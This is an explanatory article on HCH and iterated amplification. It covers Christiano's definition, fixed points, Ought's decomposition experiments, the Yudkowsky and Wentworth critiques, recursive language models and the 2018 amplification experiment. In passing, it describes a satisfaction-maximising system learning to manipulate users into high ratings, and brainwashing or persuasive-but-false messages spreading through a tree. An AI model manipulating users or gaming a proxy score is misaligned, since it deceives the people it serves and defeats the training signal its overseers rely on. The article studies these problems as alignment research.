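# Training a model toward HCH (Humans Consulting HCH) and the problem of a reliable training signal

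## What HCH is and why it cannot simply be run

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an imaginary procedure for answering questions. A person works on a question for a limited time and may consult a machine that answers exactly as that person would if they also had the machine. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published the idea in January 2016 as the best precise specification he knew of someone's "enlightened judgment", roughly what the person would conclude after far more thought than anybody has time for. The idea matters to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, because Christiano and others have proposed training AI systems to answer questions as HCH would. But nobody can run HCH, so nobody can collect its answers and train on them.

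### One question, two levels down

Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH*, best known from a later repost (paulfchristiano, 2018), starts with a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. For any question, the machine outputs the answer Hugh would give if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Since every copy may ask several questions, the consultations branch into a tree.

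Multiplying 351 by 5019 illustrates this. The example comes from *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* by Ought, a research organisation that ran experiments on breaking hard questions into small ones. Suppose Hugh can't do the multiplication in his head but knows how to break it up. He asks the machine for 300 × 5019 and 50 × 5019, and plans to add the last 5019 himself. The machine's answer to 300 × 5019 is whatever a second Hugh would say if he saw only that question and didn't know why it was asked. The second Hugh asks for 3 × 5019, which a third Hugh can work out without help. The third Hugh answers 15,057, and the second adds two zeros and returns 1,505,700. The first Hugh also gets 250,950 for 50 × 5019. He adds 1,505,700, 250,950 and 5,019, and answers 1,761,669.

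The first Hugh sees only what the second Hugh chose to write down for him, so he never sees the figure 15,057. The third Hugh never sees 351. The proposals that use HCH concern much larger questions, such as Ought's example of how to invest $100,000 for the most social good, but information flows in the same way.

Replies in HCH arrive instantly. Rafael Harth, in *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*, describes time as freezing for a person when they ask something and resuming when the answer is there. Ought explains that if consultations took real time, everyone further down would have to fit their work into the time of the person at the top, and delegating would gain nothing. Experiments with real people can't reproduce this exactly. An experimenter can stop the clock while someone waits, but then that person has extra time to think. Alternatively, a new worker can take over after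 each reply, but this loses whatever the first worker had in mind and didn't write down.

### Where the consultations stop

In a comment on Christiano's post, Richard Kennaway objected that if the real Hugh responds to a question by handing it to the machine, the simulated Hugh, as a perfect copy, must do the same. The copies would then pass the question down forever without anyone working on it. Another commenter, Vaniver, agreed that this strategy fails but pointed to one that works, in which Hugh answers whatever he can himself and splits up whatever is too complicated. Even though the copies are identical, they then receive different questions, and a Hugh far enough down gets one he can answer alone.

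Vaniver's example is a mathematical conjecture. The first Hugh can't prove it, but he could if he had lemmas A, B and C, so he asks about each one separately. The Hugh working on A would need Aa, Ab and Ac. The Hugh who receives Aa sees a proof and sends it back, and the Hugh above him uses it to answer the question about A. Hugh can also pass down a count of how often the problem has already been split, or the whole chain of questions above, so that someone notices if A depends on B, B on C, and C on A. If he makes no progress, he can report that as his answer.

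Kennaway then made the condition more precise by requiring that Hugh pass on only questions that are "smaller" than his own in some well-ordered sense. In a well-ordered collection, such as the positive whole numbers, no descending sequence goes on forever. For multiplication, the number of non-zero digits in the first factor would nearly work as a measure of size. Nobody has a ready measure for a conjecture or a question of economic policy, so Hugh has to judge for himself whether his next question is easier than the one he was given.

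### The size of a finite tree

A cruder way to guarantee an end is to ration the consultations. Ought writes f(x, n) for a procedure that takes a task x and calls on the human H at most n times:

f(x, n) = H(x, H with limit n)

Each person has a budget of further calls and decides how much of it each question may use. Unused calls come back with the answer. HCH is the limiting case in which this budget is unbounded. Ought gives its human 15 minutes per task. Harth, in a comment on Christiano's post, observed that HCH is therefore a family of procedures, one for each choice of person and thinking time.

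If everyone asks the same number of questions, three numbers fix the size of the tree: the depth d (how many levels of people), the branching factor b (how many questions each person asks) and the time t that each person has. The number of people is

1 + b + b² + … + b^(d−1) = (b^d − 1) / (b − 1)

and the total labour is t times that. A commenter with the username cousin_it asked what a tree with 10 levels, 10 questions per person and one day per person could do. It has one person at the top, ten on the second level, and a billion on the tenth, where nobody can consult anyone. Altogether that makes 1,111,111,111 people and as many person-days, or about 3 million person-years for one answer. An eleventh level would bring it to some 30 million.

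How long this would take depends on whether people ask their questions all at once or one at a time. If everyone asked all ten at once, and a billion copies could work in parallel, the answer would arrive within ten days, because any path from the top of the tree to the bottom contains only ten days of work. But people mostly choose their next question after reading the last answer. If everyone waits for each reply before asking again, no two people in the tree ever work at the same time, and the answer takes 3 million years.

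Kennaway suspected that the machine would only give Hugh the answer he would have reached unaided, but faster. But the tree does 3 million years of work, and Hugh alone doesn't have that long. People still disagree about whether that much work, split into single days, can achieve anything close to what one mind could by thinking for 3 million years. Christiano guessed that a slightly strengthened version of this tree might start without calculus and arrive at general relativity, and added that most people were less optimistic.

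Nobody could run HCH even with unlimited money, because everyone in the tree has to be the same person in the same starting state, and nobody can copy a person. A team of a billion different people would be a different procedure.

### When questions loop

The unlimited version has a difficulty that the rationed one avoids. Christiano had described it in more mathematical terms in an earlier text, *Implementing our considered judgment*. Let J be any function that takes a question and returns an answer. Let R[J] be the function that results when a person spends a few days on each question with free use of J. R[J] should be at least as good as J, because the person can always repeat J's answer. If J = R[J], then J is a fixed point of R, and further reflection changes nothing. Christiano says that such a J reflects the person's considered judgment. HCH is a fixed point in the same sense.

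At least one fixed point always exists, provided that J may answer at random. Christiano derives this from Brouwer's theorem, by which any continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex region into itself sends some point to itself. He limits questions and answers to files of one gigabyte, so there are finitely many of each, and the possible tables of answer probabilities form such a region.

The theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, but there can be many. Suppose a person answers a yes-or-no question without thinking about it, by looking up J's answer to the same question, and let p be the probability that J returns "yes". If the person repeats J's answer, the condition is p = p, which every value from 0 to 1 satisfies. If the person gives the opposite answer, the condition is p = 1 − p, which only p = 1/2 satisfies, so the theorem has to allow random answers.

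There is exactly one solution when the questions are well-founded, meaning that every chain of consultations ends with someone who answers alone. Those last answers don't depend on J, so they are fixed. The people one step up read only fixed answers, so theirs are fixed too, and by induction so are all the others. Christiano uses chess as an example. To learn whether White wins from some position, a person asks about the position after each possible move, and the recursion ends at checkmate. But positions can repeat, and a person who forgets this may ask about the same positions in a circle. Those positions can then take any value, even though the right one is a draw.

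In the comments on the HCH post, cousin_it suggested that HCH might return a "universal answer", a text that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same text as their own answer. If every copy of Hugh consults the machine before answering and reads this text, every copy returns it, which satisfies the definition of HCH. cousin_it asked whether an approximation to HCH would reach the right fixed point. Christiano agreed that when queries aren't well-founded, choosing the human does not determine what HCH is, and a class of solutions fits the definition. If one of them is bad, he replied, someone has to rule it out, and he would not count on a method happening to find a good one.

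Christiano's earlier text describes the same case, calling it a virus V, but he thought such an extreme outcome unlikely. Hugh can answer some questions directly and is unlikely to answer those with V, and perhaps no text has such power over its readers. He was more worried about circular questions that people have reasons to ask. The fuller version of *Implementing our considered judgment* describes one. Someone searching for the best design can find a candidate, ask the machine the same question, and switch if its answer looks better. If a design has any chance of turning up and beats every rival in the comparison, it ends up as the fixed point. Christiano calls this very powerful search dangerous because the winner is the design that most impresses the person comparing, which may not be the best one. He hoped people could examine their own reasoning in enough detail to catch such failures.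 If they couldn't, he would fall back on well-founded questions.

This ambiguity doesn't arise in a tree with a limited number of calls, because the calls eventually run out. It still matters for training, because a model that answers with the help of its own answers has no built-in bottom level.

### Versions that someone could build

Christiano called HCH an "inaccessible ideal" and defined three realisable versions, each of which replaces the machine with an existing kind of system. HCHᴾ is a prediction algorithm P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. Max-HCHᴬ uses a reinforcement learning algorithm A, which learns by trial and error to produce highly scored outputs. It is A's output when A maximises the evaluation of a human who has consulted max-HCHᴬ. The third version is a market's forecast of what a human will say after consulting that same forecast.

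Christiano warns that HCHᴾ is "totally different" from P's prediction of HCH. If P is good at arithmetic and is asked to predict what the ideal tree would say about 351 × 5019, it can work out the product and output 1,761,669, since a competent tree would get it right. In HCHᴾ, P must instead predict the answer of a human who has just read P's replies to the smaller questions. If P got 300 × 5019 wrong, the human will add up wrong numbers, and the accurate prediction is a wrong total. So HCHᴾ will generally predict HCH less well than P's direct guess does, as Christiano says, but it is easier to build. We can let a person consult P and record their answer, whereas nobody has ever recorded an answer from HCH.

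None of the three can be more capable than the predictor, learner or market inside it. Christiano's intuition was that max-HCHᴬ could probably match its learner, but that the other two probably could not match the predictor or market inside them. He also thought that in all three, a human who is more guarded about what to read and believe makes the system reflect that human's interests better but leaves it less capable.

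Strong HCH changes the ideal itself. In the 2016 version, now often called weak HCH, a consultation is one question and one answer. In strong HCH, a person can send follow-up messages to the same copy and refer to that copy in messages to others. Ought explains this with pointers, short labels that stand for something without displaying it. A person can pass on a label for a list with a million entries, far more than anyone could read in 15 minutes, and the recipient opens only the part they need. A label can also stand for a colleague at a particular moment in a conversation, so that several people can continue from that moment in different directions. Nobody can do this with real people, because a person's state of mind can't be saved and restarted.

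### Three ways to read the definition

People who argue about HCH often expect different things from it. In *Epistemology of HCH*, Adam Shimi distinguishes three readings. The first treats HCH as a philosophical abstraction that stands in for vague intuitions about enlightened judgment, such as that it should draw on many perspectives and shouldn't change without new information. HCH is then judged by how well it fits those intuitions. Shimi takes a possible misfit from Joe Collman's argument that an altruistic human in the tree might ignore the question and supply more valuable information, such as information about a cure for a cancer. That might be good for the world, but few people would call it an enlightened judgment about the question. The multiple fixed points are also a problem for this reading, because a text that brainwashes its readers satisfies the equation, yet nobody would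 consider it wise.

The second reading treats HCH as an intermediate alignment scheme, halfway between an ideal and a plan. Shimi compares it with coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal that defines what someone truly wants as what they would want if they knew all the facts and had time to consider every option. That definition specifies a goal but not how to build anything that achieves it. HCH consists of people, questions and answers, which engineers can try to approximate. They can then ask how close an approximation gets and what resources it requires.

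On the third reading, HCH is an abstract model of computation, like the Turing machine. Researchers treat the human as a black box with certain guaranteed abilities and ask which problems a tree of such boxes can solve, and how many calls it needs. Ought notes that recursion with pointers is computationally universal, meaning that people following simple rules could in principle carry out any computer program this way. This does not show that a person would know which program to carry out. Training a model toward HCH mostly relies on the second reading, but it also assumes, as the first does, that HCH's answers are worth having.

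### Training toward answers that nobody has

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train it, engineers choose a loss, a number that is higher when the model's output on an example is worse. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then takes a small random batch of examples, computes whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss on that batch, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times. Each update replaces the weights w with w − η∇L(w), where L is the loss, η is a small step size, and the gradient ∇L(w) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

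In imitation, a model is trained on questions paired with answers that someone else gave. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the recorded answer, so the loss is about 1.6 when that probability is 0.2 and about 0.1 when it is 0.9. The training signal is whatever determines the direction of an update, which here is the recorded answers and in other methods may be labels, scores or comparisons. It is the only information SGD uses about what the engineers want.

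*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where a training signal can come from. For the game of Go, a program can check who won. For labelling images or driving well, people can demonstrate the task or judge the result. Some tasks, such as setting economic policy, are "beyond human scale", meaning that no single person can do them or judge them well. Waiting several years to see how the economy grew would make training very slow. Engineers then tend to use a measurable proxy that usually tracks what they want, but a model that optimises the proxy strongly can score well without achieving the aim. For example, a system that maximises reported user satisfaction may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

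HCH was supposed to supply a better target for such tasks, but it is too large for people to run. Imitating it directly would require a list of its answers, and one answer from the ten-level tree would take 3 million person-years. Its scores are no easier to get. In an earlier version of his post, also titled *Humans consulting HCH*, Christiano considers a learner that maximises the score HCH itself would assign. He expects better actions from it than from max-HCHᴬ, but nobody can give feedback on those scores, so conventional techniques can't train it.

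People can carry out a single step. Given some function J, a person can spend a few days with it and produce R[J]'s answer to one question. *Implementing our considered judgment* builds a procedure from this step. A predictor answers nearly all questions alone. One time in a hundred, a person also answers a randomly generated question with the predictor's help, and that question and answer are added to the log from which the predictor learns. If its predictions were perfect, they would satisfy J = R[J]. Christiano saw at once that this would fail with an imperfect predictor. Almost all random strings are gibberish, so a predictor could be right on 99.999% of them and wrong on every meaningful question. His fix was to draw the training questions from the predictor's own forecast of what people and their helpers actually ask.

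That improves the choice of questions but doesn't change the answers. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, notes that repeatedly training a model to imitate a human who consults that model leads to HCH only in the limit of infinite data, model size and training time. Before that limit, the model is sometimes wrong, and the human may copy its mistakes into the label. If nobody can obtain even one answer from HCH for comparison, what training signal could move a model toward HCH rather than toward whatever the human and a flawed model happen to agree on?

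## What a tree of short consultations could work out

Training a model toward HCH makes sense only if the tree can answer questions that one person can't. Each person in it has little time and sees little of what the others do, so the result depends on how well they can divide the work. The factored cognition hypothesis is the claim that they can divide it well enough. *Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans) gives a loose version, in which people can solve complex cognitive tasks by repeatedly splitting them into self-contained pieces that are easier than the original. A piece is self-contained if someone can solve it without knowing what it is for. For example, a hard physics problem would have to be split into questions that a person could answer without knowing that physics was involved. Ordinary division of labour demands less, because the engineers who design a car's steering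 know it is for a car.

Some questions clearly split into smaller ones. If someone wants to know where to buy a house, one copy of them can check safety in a neighbourhood, another can check prices there, and others can compare neighbourhoods in pairs until one is left. Exercises halfway through a maths textbook look much harder to split. A student works up to them by solving easier ones, picking up concepts and a feel for which methods work. Ought singled out such problems in 2018 as particularly challenging, because people with 15 minutes each would have to write down everything a student normally absorbs, and nobody knew quite how to do that.

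Individual mistakes can also spoil the tree's answer. Suppose the tree has three levels with ten questions per person, which makes 111 people, and each of them errs 1% of the time. If any error spoils the final answer, the answer is right with probability 0.99¹¹¹, or about 33%. Ought points out that a computation can fail even when everyone responds sensibly to what they see, because nobody sees the whole. It suggested letting people improve finished answers, or ask about the record of all questions and answers. But examining a huge record in small pieces is itself a hard problem, and a tree that can't yet solve hard problems may not be able to do it.

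### General relativity and Hessian-free optimisation

Christiano guessed that the ten-level tree could get from no calculus to general relativity. In the comments under his post, cousin_it objected that one day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus, and asked what people at the various levels would be doing all day. Nobody answered. However much labour the tree has available, each person in it can learn only as much as a day's study allows.

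Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had made the same point with a harder example in March 2018. He imagined copies of a smart person who starts the day knowing only arithmetic, understands algebra by the evening, and then stops. He asked how any number of these copies could invent Hessian-free optimisation.

This is a method for training neural networks. Plain gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss. A method that also uses the curvature can take better steps, but for a model with n weights the curvature is a table of n² second derivatives, called the Hessian. With a million weights, that is a trillion entries. Hessian-free methods never write the table down. They need only its product with some direction v, and they can estimate this from two gradients, for a small number ε:

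(∇L(w + εv) − ∇L(w)) / ε

Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimisation because it has no everyday metaphor. People can think of a second derivative as acceleration, but he doubted that any metaphor could explain Hessian-free optimisation well enough for someone without calculus to use it in a design. Even if such a metaphor existed, he thought a person who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to come up with it.

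Yudkowsky also ruled out having people in the tree blindly run a program that invents the method. Later that year, Ought showed how little understanding people need to run a program. Its engineer Derek Elkins used a question-answering program to evaluate two tiny expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, while the software stored each step. According to Ought (2018), the stored steps were enough to evaluate every later expression automatically. But Yudkowsky wanted to know how the people in the tree would find the right program.

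Christiano agreed that consulting copies can't achieve more than letting the person think for as long as they like. He didn't see this as a strong objection, because he expected even people with only a short time each to converge eventually on good enough answers. Yudkowsky granted that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do good things, but he understood the training scheme to involve people who work for one day, since nobody could collect enough examples if each took a month.

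Christiano proposed an experiment. It couldn't be about Hessian-free optimisation itself, because inventing algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, but he thought decomposition could do things that looked even harder to him. He first wanted to know more precisely what Yudkowsky expected to fail, so that they could find simple tasks on which their predictions differed. They didn't settle on one in that exchange. Much of their disagreement is about whether notes can replace learning. The tree can hold a complete calculus textbook, but someone with only one day to read still has to see that curvature is worth using.

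### Tests with people

Ought ran two kinds of experiment in late 2018. One used Mosaic, a web app in which people work on a tree of questions, seeing only one at a time. Ought held seven one-hour sessions with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. In all but one session, they answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test, usually with 90 seconds for each piece of work. Someone working alone needs 5 to 10 minutes for such a question, but the groups needed at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few.

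Ought was confident that the participants could learn to solve these questions reliably with more practice and more time. It described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and said the sessions had probably not reached its core difficulties. The 90-second limit had also made people frantic, which may have made the task unnecessarily hard. Ought therefore leaned toward giving each person more time and limiting how much they could read and write, for example to 400 characters.

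The other experiment, Relay, used a chain of programmers instead of a tree. Each programmer spent ten minutes on a problem from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles, and then handed their notes and code to someone new to the problem. One of these players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. *Solving math problems by relay* reports that 103 volunteers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them and solved four.

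Four out of 40 is a better result than it sounds, because most chains had no time to spare for handovers. Forty-eight hours spread over 40 problems is 72 minutes each, about what one person would need. Some players couldn't have solved the problems alone either, and nobody ran a controlled comparison. But the longest chain, with 41 players and nearly seven hours, also failed. One line of code treated the first digit of a number wrongly, and the program was too complicated for any player to find the bug in ten minutes.

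One participant recalled opening ten-page documents that took a whole turn to read. The same participant made the most progress when a previous player had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which could be done without understanding the full problem. On the Prize Strings problem, players quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer. So players could do self-contained pieces in ten minutes, but often failed to leave such pieces for the next player.

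During 2019 Ought switched from dividing up tasks to dividing up the evaluation of someone else's work. Ought (2020) had people judge arguments for claims about film reviews. Each argument was a tree at most two levels deep, with subclaims supporting the main claim and quotations supporting the subclaims. A judge saw one step, without the review or the other steps, and estimated how likely the claim was to be true given its support. Judges caught some false claims by spotting an implausible step. But they disagreed so often about which steps were valid that Ought called the method brittle, even for arguments with one to five steps. Ought hoped that larger trees, better guidelines and other kinds of evidence would help.

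### Wentworth's argument from real organisations

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that the outcome of such experiments was predictable, because companies try to divide mental work every day and are bad at it. He called HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy" but warned readers that he was giving his uharitable intuitions, not his considered view. He wrote that most bureaucrats are decent people who honestly try to help, and he blamed the problems of bureaucracies on a lack of good coordination and clear boundaries between people's work, rather than bad intentions.

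One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who drafts a contract with a lawyer. The owner knows what the contract should achieve and the lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth expected an owner who also knew the law to write a much better one. People have had this problem for centuries, with plenty of money at stake, and still have no good general solution. Wentworth accepted that some work splits well, as production lines show. But anyone who relies on splitting to align AI has to split almost every problem, and even one that people can't split may ruin the result.

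He also expected the tree to favour persuasive messages over true ones, which could happen even if everyone meant well. Suppose someone far down the tree ignores their question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know X. If the argument is catchy, the next person up passes it on, whether or not it is correct. An exponentially large tree contains many such messages, and those that reach the top are the ones people found hardest not to pass on.

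Wei Dai, a longtime writer on alignment, replied that economists explain most waste in organisations by the conflicting interests of their members. Copies of one person share the same interests, so much of that waste should disappear. Wentworth answered that he had worked in start-ups of about 20 people who basically wanted the same thing, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. Another commenter described housemates who trusted each other completely during the pandemic but spent hours each week negotiating rules. They saved most of that time by charging a dollar for every one-in-a-million risk of infection someone took. Even with shared goals, people had trouble knowing how much their actions burdened the others. Dai, who was sceptical of HCH for other reasons, thought that a tree with unlimited free labour could work this out.

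Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out that everyone in a company has to learn its procedures, whereas if one model fills every position, engineers need to teach it an elaborate procedure only once. Wentworth accepted this point, but said that it should then be central to the proposals and that people should be testing it. Shah also observed that repeated training could approximate an organisation far larger than any that exists. Wentworth was less impressed by this, because in his experience the problems of bureaucracies grow with their size.

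Another commenter objected that nearly all companies that sell for over $100 million have more than 100 employees, so dividing work must help. Wentworth replied that 100 people get more done in a month than one person. The factored cognition hypothesis also requires that none of them does a large part of the thinking. A commenter who had worked on hardware teams explained why this is hard. The ten people on such a team constantly explain things to each other until their knowledge overlaps heavily, because the best fix for a problem with a laser may be a different algorithm. He expected the project to collapse if the ten were replaced by 100 people who each had a tenth of the time.

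The Relay results can't settle this dispute. Wentworth cited a participant who found the shared notes mostly useless and said that someone would eventually ignore them and solve the whole problem in one turn. The Prize Strings chains don't fit that description, though many other chains may. Before anyone played, Shah predicted that one proposed puzzle would take more than 50 times as long by relay, but he was still optimistic about trees of identical, well-prepared agents. That version can't be tested with people because it would require copies of a person.

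### Language models that call themselves

Language models are easy to copy. In 2019, Ought used them to split questions and reached 30% accuracy on a set of complex web questions. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Kraska and Khattab let much stronger models decide for themselves how to divide a task.

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, which for OpenAI's GPT-5 is 272,000 tokens (short pieces of words). A recursive language model keeps the input outside this window, as a variable in a programming environment. It works as follows:

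1. The model at the top, called the root, sees only the input's length, a short sample and instructions for accessing the rest.
2. It writes code that searches the input or cuts it up. The code can send pieces to further copies of the model, inside a loop if necessary, and store their answers.
3. The root sees a shortened printout of the results and writes more code, until it marks something as the final answer.

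The variable serves the same purpose as Ought's pointers. In the main experiments, GPT-5 was the root and the cheaper GPT-5-mini answered the calls. The questions in BrowseComp-Plus have answers scattered across 1,000 documents. In OOLONG, the model has to classify nearly every line of a long list by its meaning and combine the results, and in OOLONG-Pairs it has to consider nearly every pair of lines. The table gives scores out of 100 and the average cost per question.

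| Set-up | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0.0 (input too long) | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Input as a variable, no calls | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| One level of calls | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| Two levels | 92.0 ($0.55) | 56.5 ($1.10) | 65.5 ($0.33) |
| Three levels | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

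On BrowseComp-Plus, nearly all of the gain comes from storing the input as a variable. OpenCode, a coding assistant that was given the documents as a file, scored slightly higher, at 94.0. Splitting the work among copies matters when the answer depends on the whole input. On OOLONG-Pairs, the score rises with every level, while OpenCode reached only 4.8.

Deeper recursion doesn't help every model. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, scored 48.0 on OOLONG with one level of calls but only 26.0 with two. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to errors in the model's code, which spread once the called copies write code too. They also had to warn this model against making too many calls, because otherwise it made thousands for basic tasks. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with the open models DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, describes similar failures, including redundant calls, badly formatted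 answers, long delays and sharp increases in token use.

Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of problems whose parts depend on one another. This test is closer to the factored cognition hypothesis because the difficulty lies in long chains of reasoning. The model solved 38.7% of the problems alone, 50.6% as a recursive model with one level of calls, and 65.6% when it was also given hints on how to decompose them. In mathematics, the score fell from 26.0% to 5.6% when the recursive model had to decompose the problems itself, but rose to 32.0% with hints. In computer science, it fell from 40.4% to 11.0% without hints and rose to 46.0% with them. The model could evidently solve many of the pieces but often split the problems badly. In chess, the score rose from 36.6% to 93.0% without hints, but the model could also run ordinary code there, so the recursive calls may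 not explain the gain.

Models can learn some of this skill from few examples. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 1,000 records of a larger model working recursively, and its scores on their four main tasks rose by a median of 28.3%. They focused on teaching the root to manage the input and the calls, because answering a call takes little more than general ability.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies a stricter division of work. For each subproblem, the model opens a separate context, solves it there and returns only the answer. An ordinary model computes its next step from x, everything written so far, while the recursive one uses only Π(x), the part of x that belongs to the current subproblem. Information flows much as it does between the Hughs who multiply 351 by 5019. The paper reports that such models generalise out of domain,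 to problems unlike those they trained on. One plausible reason is that a subproblem looks the same to the model wherever it comes up.

Capable models can divide some large tasks among copies of themselves, at a reasonable price, and get answers that one copy can't. Each copy has far more to work with than a person in HCH would. According to GPT-5's instructions, a single call can handle around 500,000 characters, whereas Ought considered giving its participants 400. The model answering each call also already knows calculus, from training on text by people who studied it for years. Testing Yudkowsky's challenge would require a tree whose members all start without the concept they need and can pass it on only in notes.

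## One round of amplification and distillation

Nobody can collect an answer from HCH, but a person can answer a question with help from the current model. Iterated amplification trains the model on these answers. Christiano and colleagues call the person H and the model X, and write Amplify(H, X) for H answering a question by consulting several copies of X. Producing that answer is the amplification step. The distillation step then trains X to give the same answer directly, without help. H consults the improved X on further questions, and the cycle repeats.

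X can learn something from this only if H and several copies of X answer better together than one copy does. Christiano and colleagues argue that even a small advantage is enough, such as ten copies doing 10% better than one. The copies can also work one after another, so it doesn't matter if a task is hard to do in parallel.

### The procedure

A person couldn't answer the millions of questions that X trains on. The 2018 method therefore adds another model, H′, which learns to imitate H's part of the work. Four processes run at the same time:

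1. A program draws a question Q from a chosen distribution. H asks a subquestion Q₁, X replies with A₁, and H asks the next one. After a fixed number k of subquestions, H gives a final answer A. The program stores the transcript (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A).
2. H′ trains on the transcripts to predict which subquestions H asks and which final answer H gives.
3. The program draws many more questions. H′ and X answer them together in the same way, and the program keeps only Q and A.
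4. X trains on these pairs by supervised learning, which makes the recorded answers more probable.

So the labels that X trains on come from H′, and H only supplies examples of how to split questions and combine replies. Learning these two steps is much less work than learning to produce whole answers, so H′ should need much less data than X. But H has to keep supplying transcripts after the first few thousand, because X's replies change as it improves and H′ has to learn how H responds to the new ones.

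X starts with random weights, and its first replies are useless. H can still answer the easiest questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X's answers to work out slightly harder questions, X learns to copy those answers too, and so on.

Each label involves only one level of consultation, because X replies at once and consults nobody. The deeper levels come from earlier training. Suppose that training happened in separate rounds and that X copied its labels perfectly. X₁ would learn from H alone, so it would answer like a tree with one person. X₂ would learn from H consulting X₁, so it would answer like a tree with two levels. In general

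Xₙ₊₁ = Amplify(H, Xₙ)

and Xₙ answers like a tree with n levels. The ten-level tree with ten questions per person contains over a billion people, but a label from it would cost one person's work and ten replies from X₉. If X eventually stops changing, then X = Amplify(H, X), which is the equation that defines HCH. Real copies are imperfect, so how close X gets depends on what happens to the errors along the way.

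### The thirteenth power of a permutation

One of the five tasks in the 2018 experiment is small enough to do by hand. Imagine eight numbered seats and a rule σ that tells the person in each seat where to move, with no two people moving to the same seat. Such a rule is a permutation. Let the moves be

1 → 4 → 6 → 8 → 2 → 7 → 5 → 3 → 1

The question is where someone who starts in seat 1 sits after 13 moves, written σ¹³(1). H splits such questions by halving the number of moves:

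σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

Since 13 = 2 × 6 + 1, H needs two jumps of six moves and then a single move. H asks X where someone in seat 1 sits after six moves, and X outputs "5". H asks the same about seat 5, and X outputs "2". H then looks up the single move from seat 2, which leads to seat 7. The pair "σ¹³(1), 7" goes into X's training data.

H gets the correct answer to the last of these questions directly from the data, without asking X. Christiano and colleagues call this a primitive question. For the label to be right, X must therefore be right about σ⁶(1) and σ⁶(5). The label doesn't depend on whether X can compute eighth powers, or sixth powers from any other seat.

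X learned its sixth powers in the same way. H split σ⁶(1) into two jumps of three moves, from seat 1 to seat 8 and from seat 8 to seat 5. For σ⁶(5), the jumps go from seat 5 to seat 4 and from seat 4 to seat 2. H can work out each jump with three lookups and no help from X. The full tree for σ¹³(1) contains seven copies of H, one for the thirteenth power, two for the sixth powers and four for the cubes, and they make 13 lookups in total. Training never runs this tree, because X can give the sixth powers in one step by the time training reaches thirteenth powers.

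Now suppose X gets the first jump wrong and replies "3". H asks about six moves from seat 3, X correctly replies "7", and the lookup gives seat 5. Seat 5 is an ordinary answer, so H has no reason to object, and X trains on the wrong label.

Small errors can add up quickly. Suppose that X always learns its labels with 99% accuracy, that mistakes are independent, and that mistakes never cancel. X then gets 99% of cubes right. A label for a sixth power needs two correct cubes, so 98% of those labels are right, and X gets 97% of sixth powers right. For thirteenth powers, 94% of the labels are right, and X gets 93% right. For powers from 32 to 63, which need two more levels, X's accuracy drops to 73%. X therefore has to become almost perfect on easy questions before the labels for hard ones are reliable.

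Christiano and colleagues observed both of these losses on this task. At every level, X was less accurate than Amplify(H′, X), which it was learning to copy. Amplify(H′, X) was slightly less accurate at each level than X was one level below, because it needed several correct replies from X at that lower level.

### Five tasks and a program in place of H

In the experiment, H was a short hand-written program. Each question included a set of facts, such as the moves of a permutation or the links in a network. X received all the facts, while H received only the few it requested. The table gives the five tasks, a simplified version of how H split each one, and how often the training called H.

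| Task | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x end up after k moves? | Two jumps of half the length, plus one move if k is odd | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of x, if x is defined as f(y, z)? | Ask for the values of y and z, then look up f | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of points containing x? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
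| Shortest path | How many links lead from x to y? | Find the first point on the way, ask for the distance from there, add 1 | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of f over all binary strings that fit a pattern with gaps? | Fill the first gap with 0 and then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained models on the correct answers, which took tens of millions of examples. Amplification solved the same tasks without seeing those answers and needed at most modestly more training steps. It used about twice as much computation per question, because producing a label took roughly as much computation as training on it. Each label required between 3 and 10 calls to both X and H′, and X then trained on it about ten times.

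A person could conceivably supply 6,000 to 24,000 calls, which is far fewer than tens of millions of answers. But these splits follow one fixed rule per task. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more examples, since H′ might have to be a good language model just to predict what a person would ask. They still expected splitting to be easier to learn than the whole task.

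X's labels change whenever X changes, which can make training unstable. The copy of X that answered subquestions therefore used a running average of X's weights over about 1,000 batches, so it lagged behind the version in training. Q-learning, a method for learning from rewards, uses a lagged copy for the same reason. Early trials suggested that the averaging helped, and it didn't noticeably slow learning.

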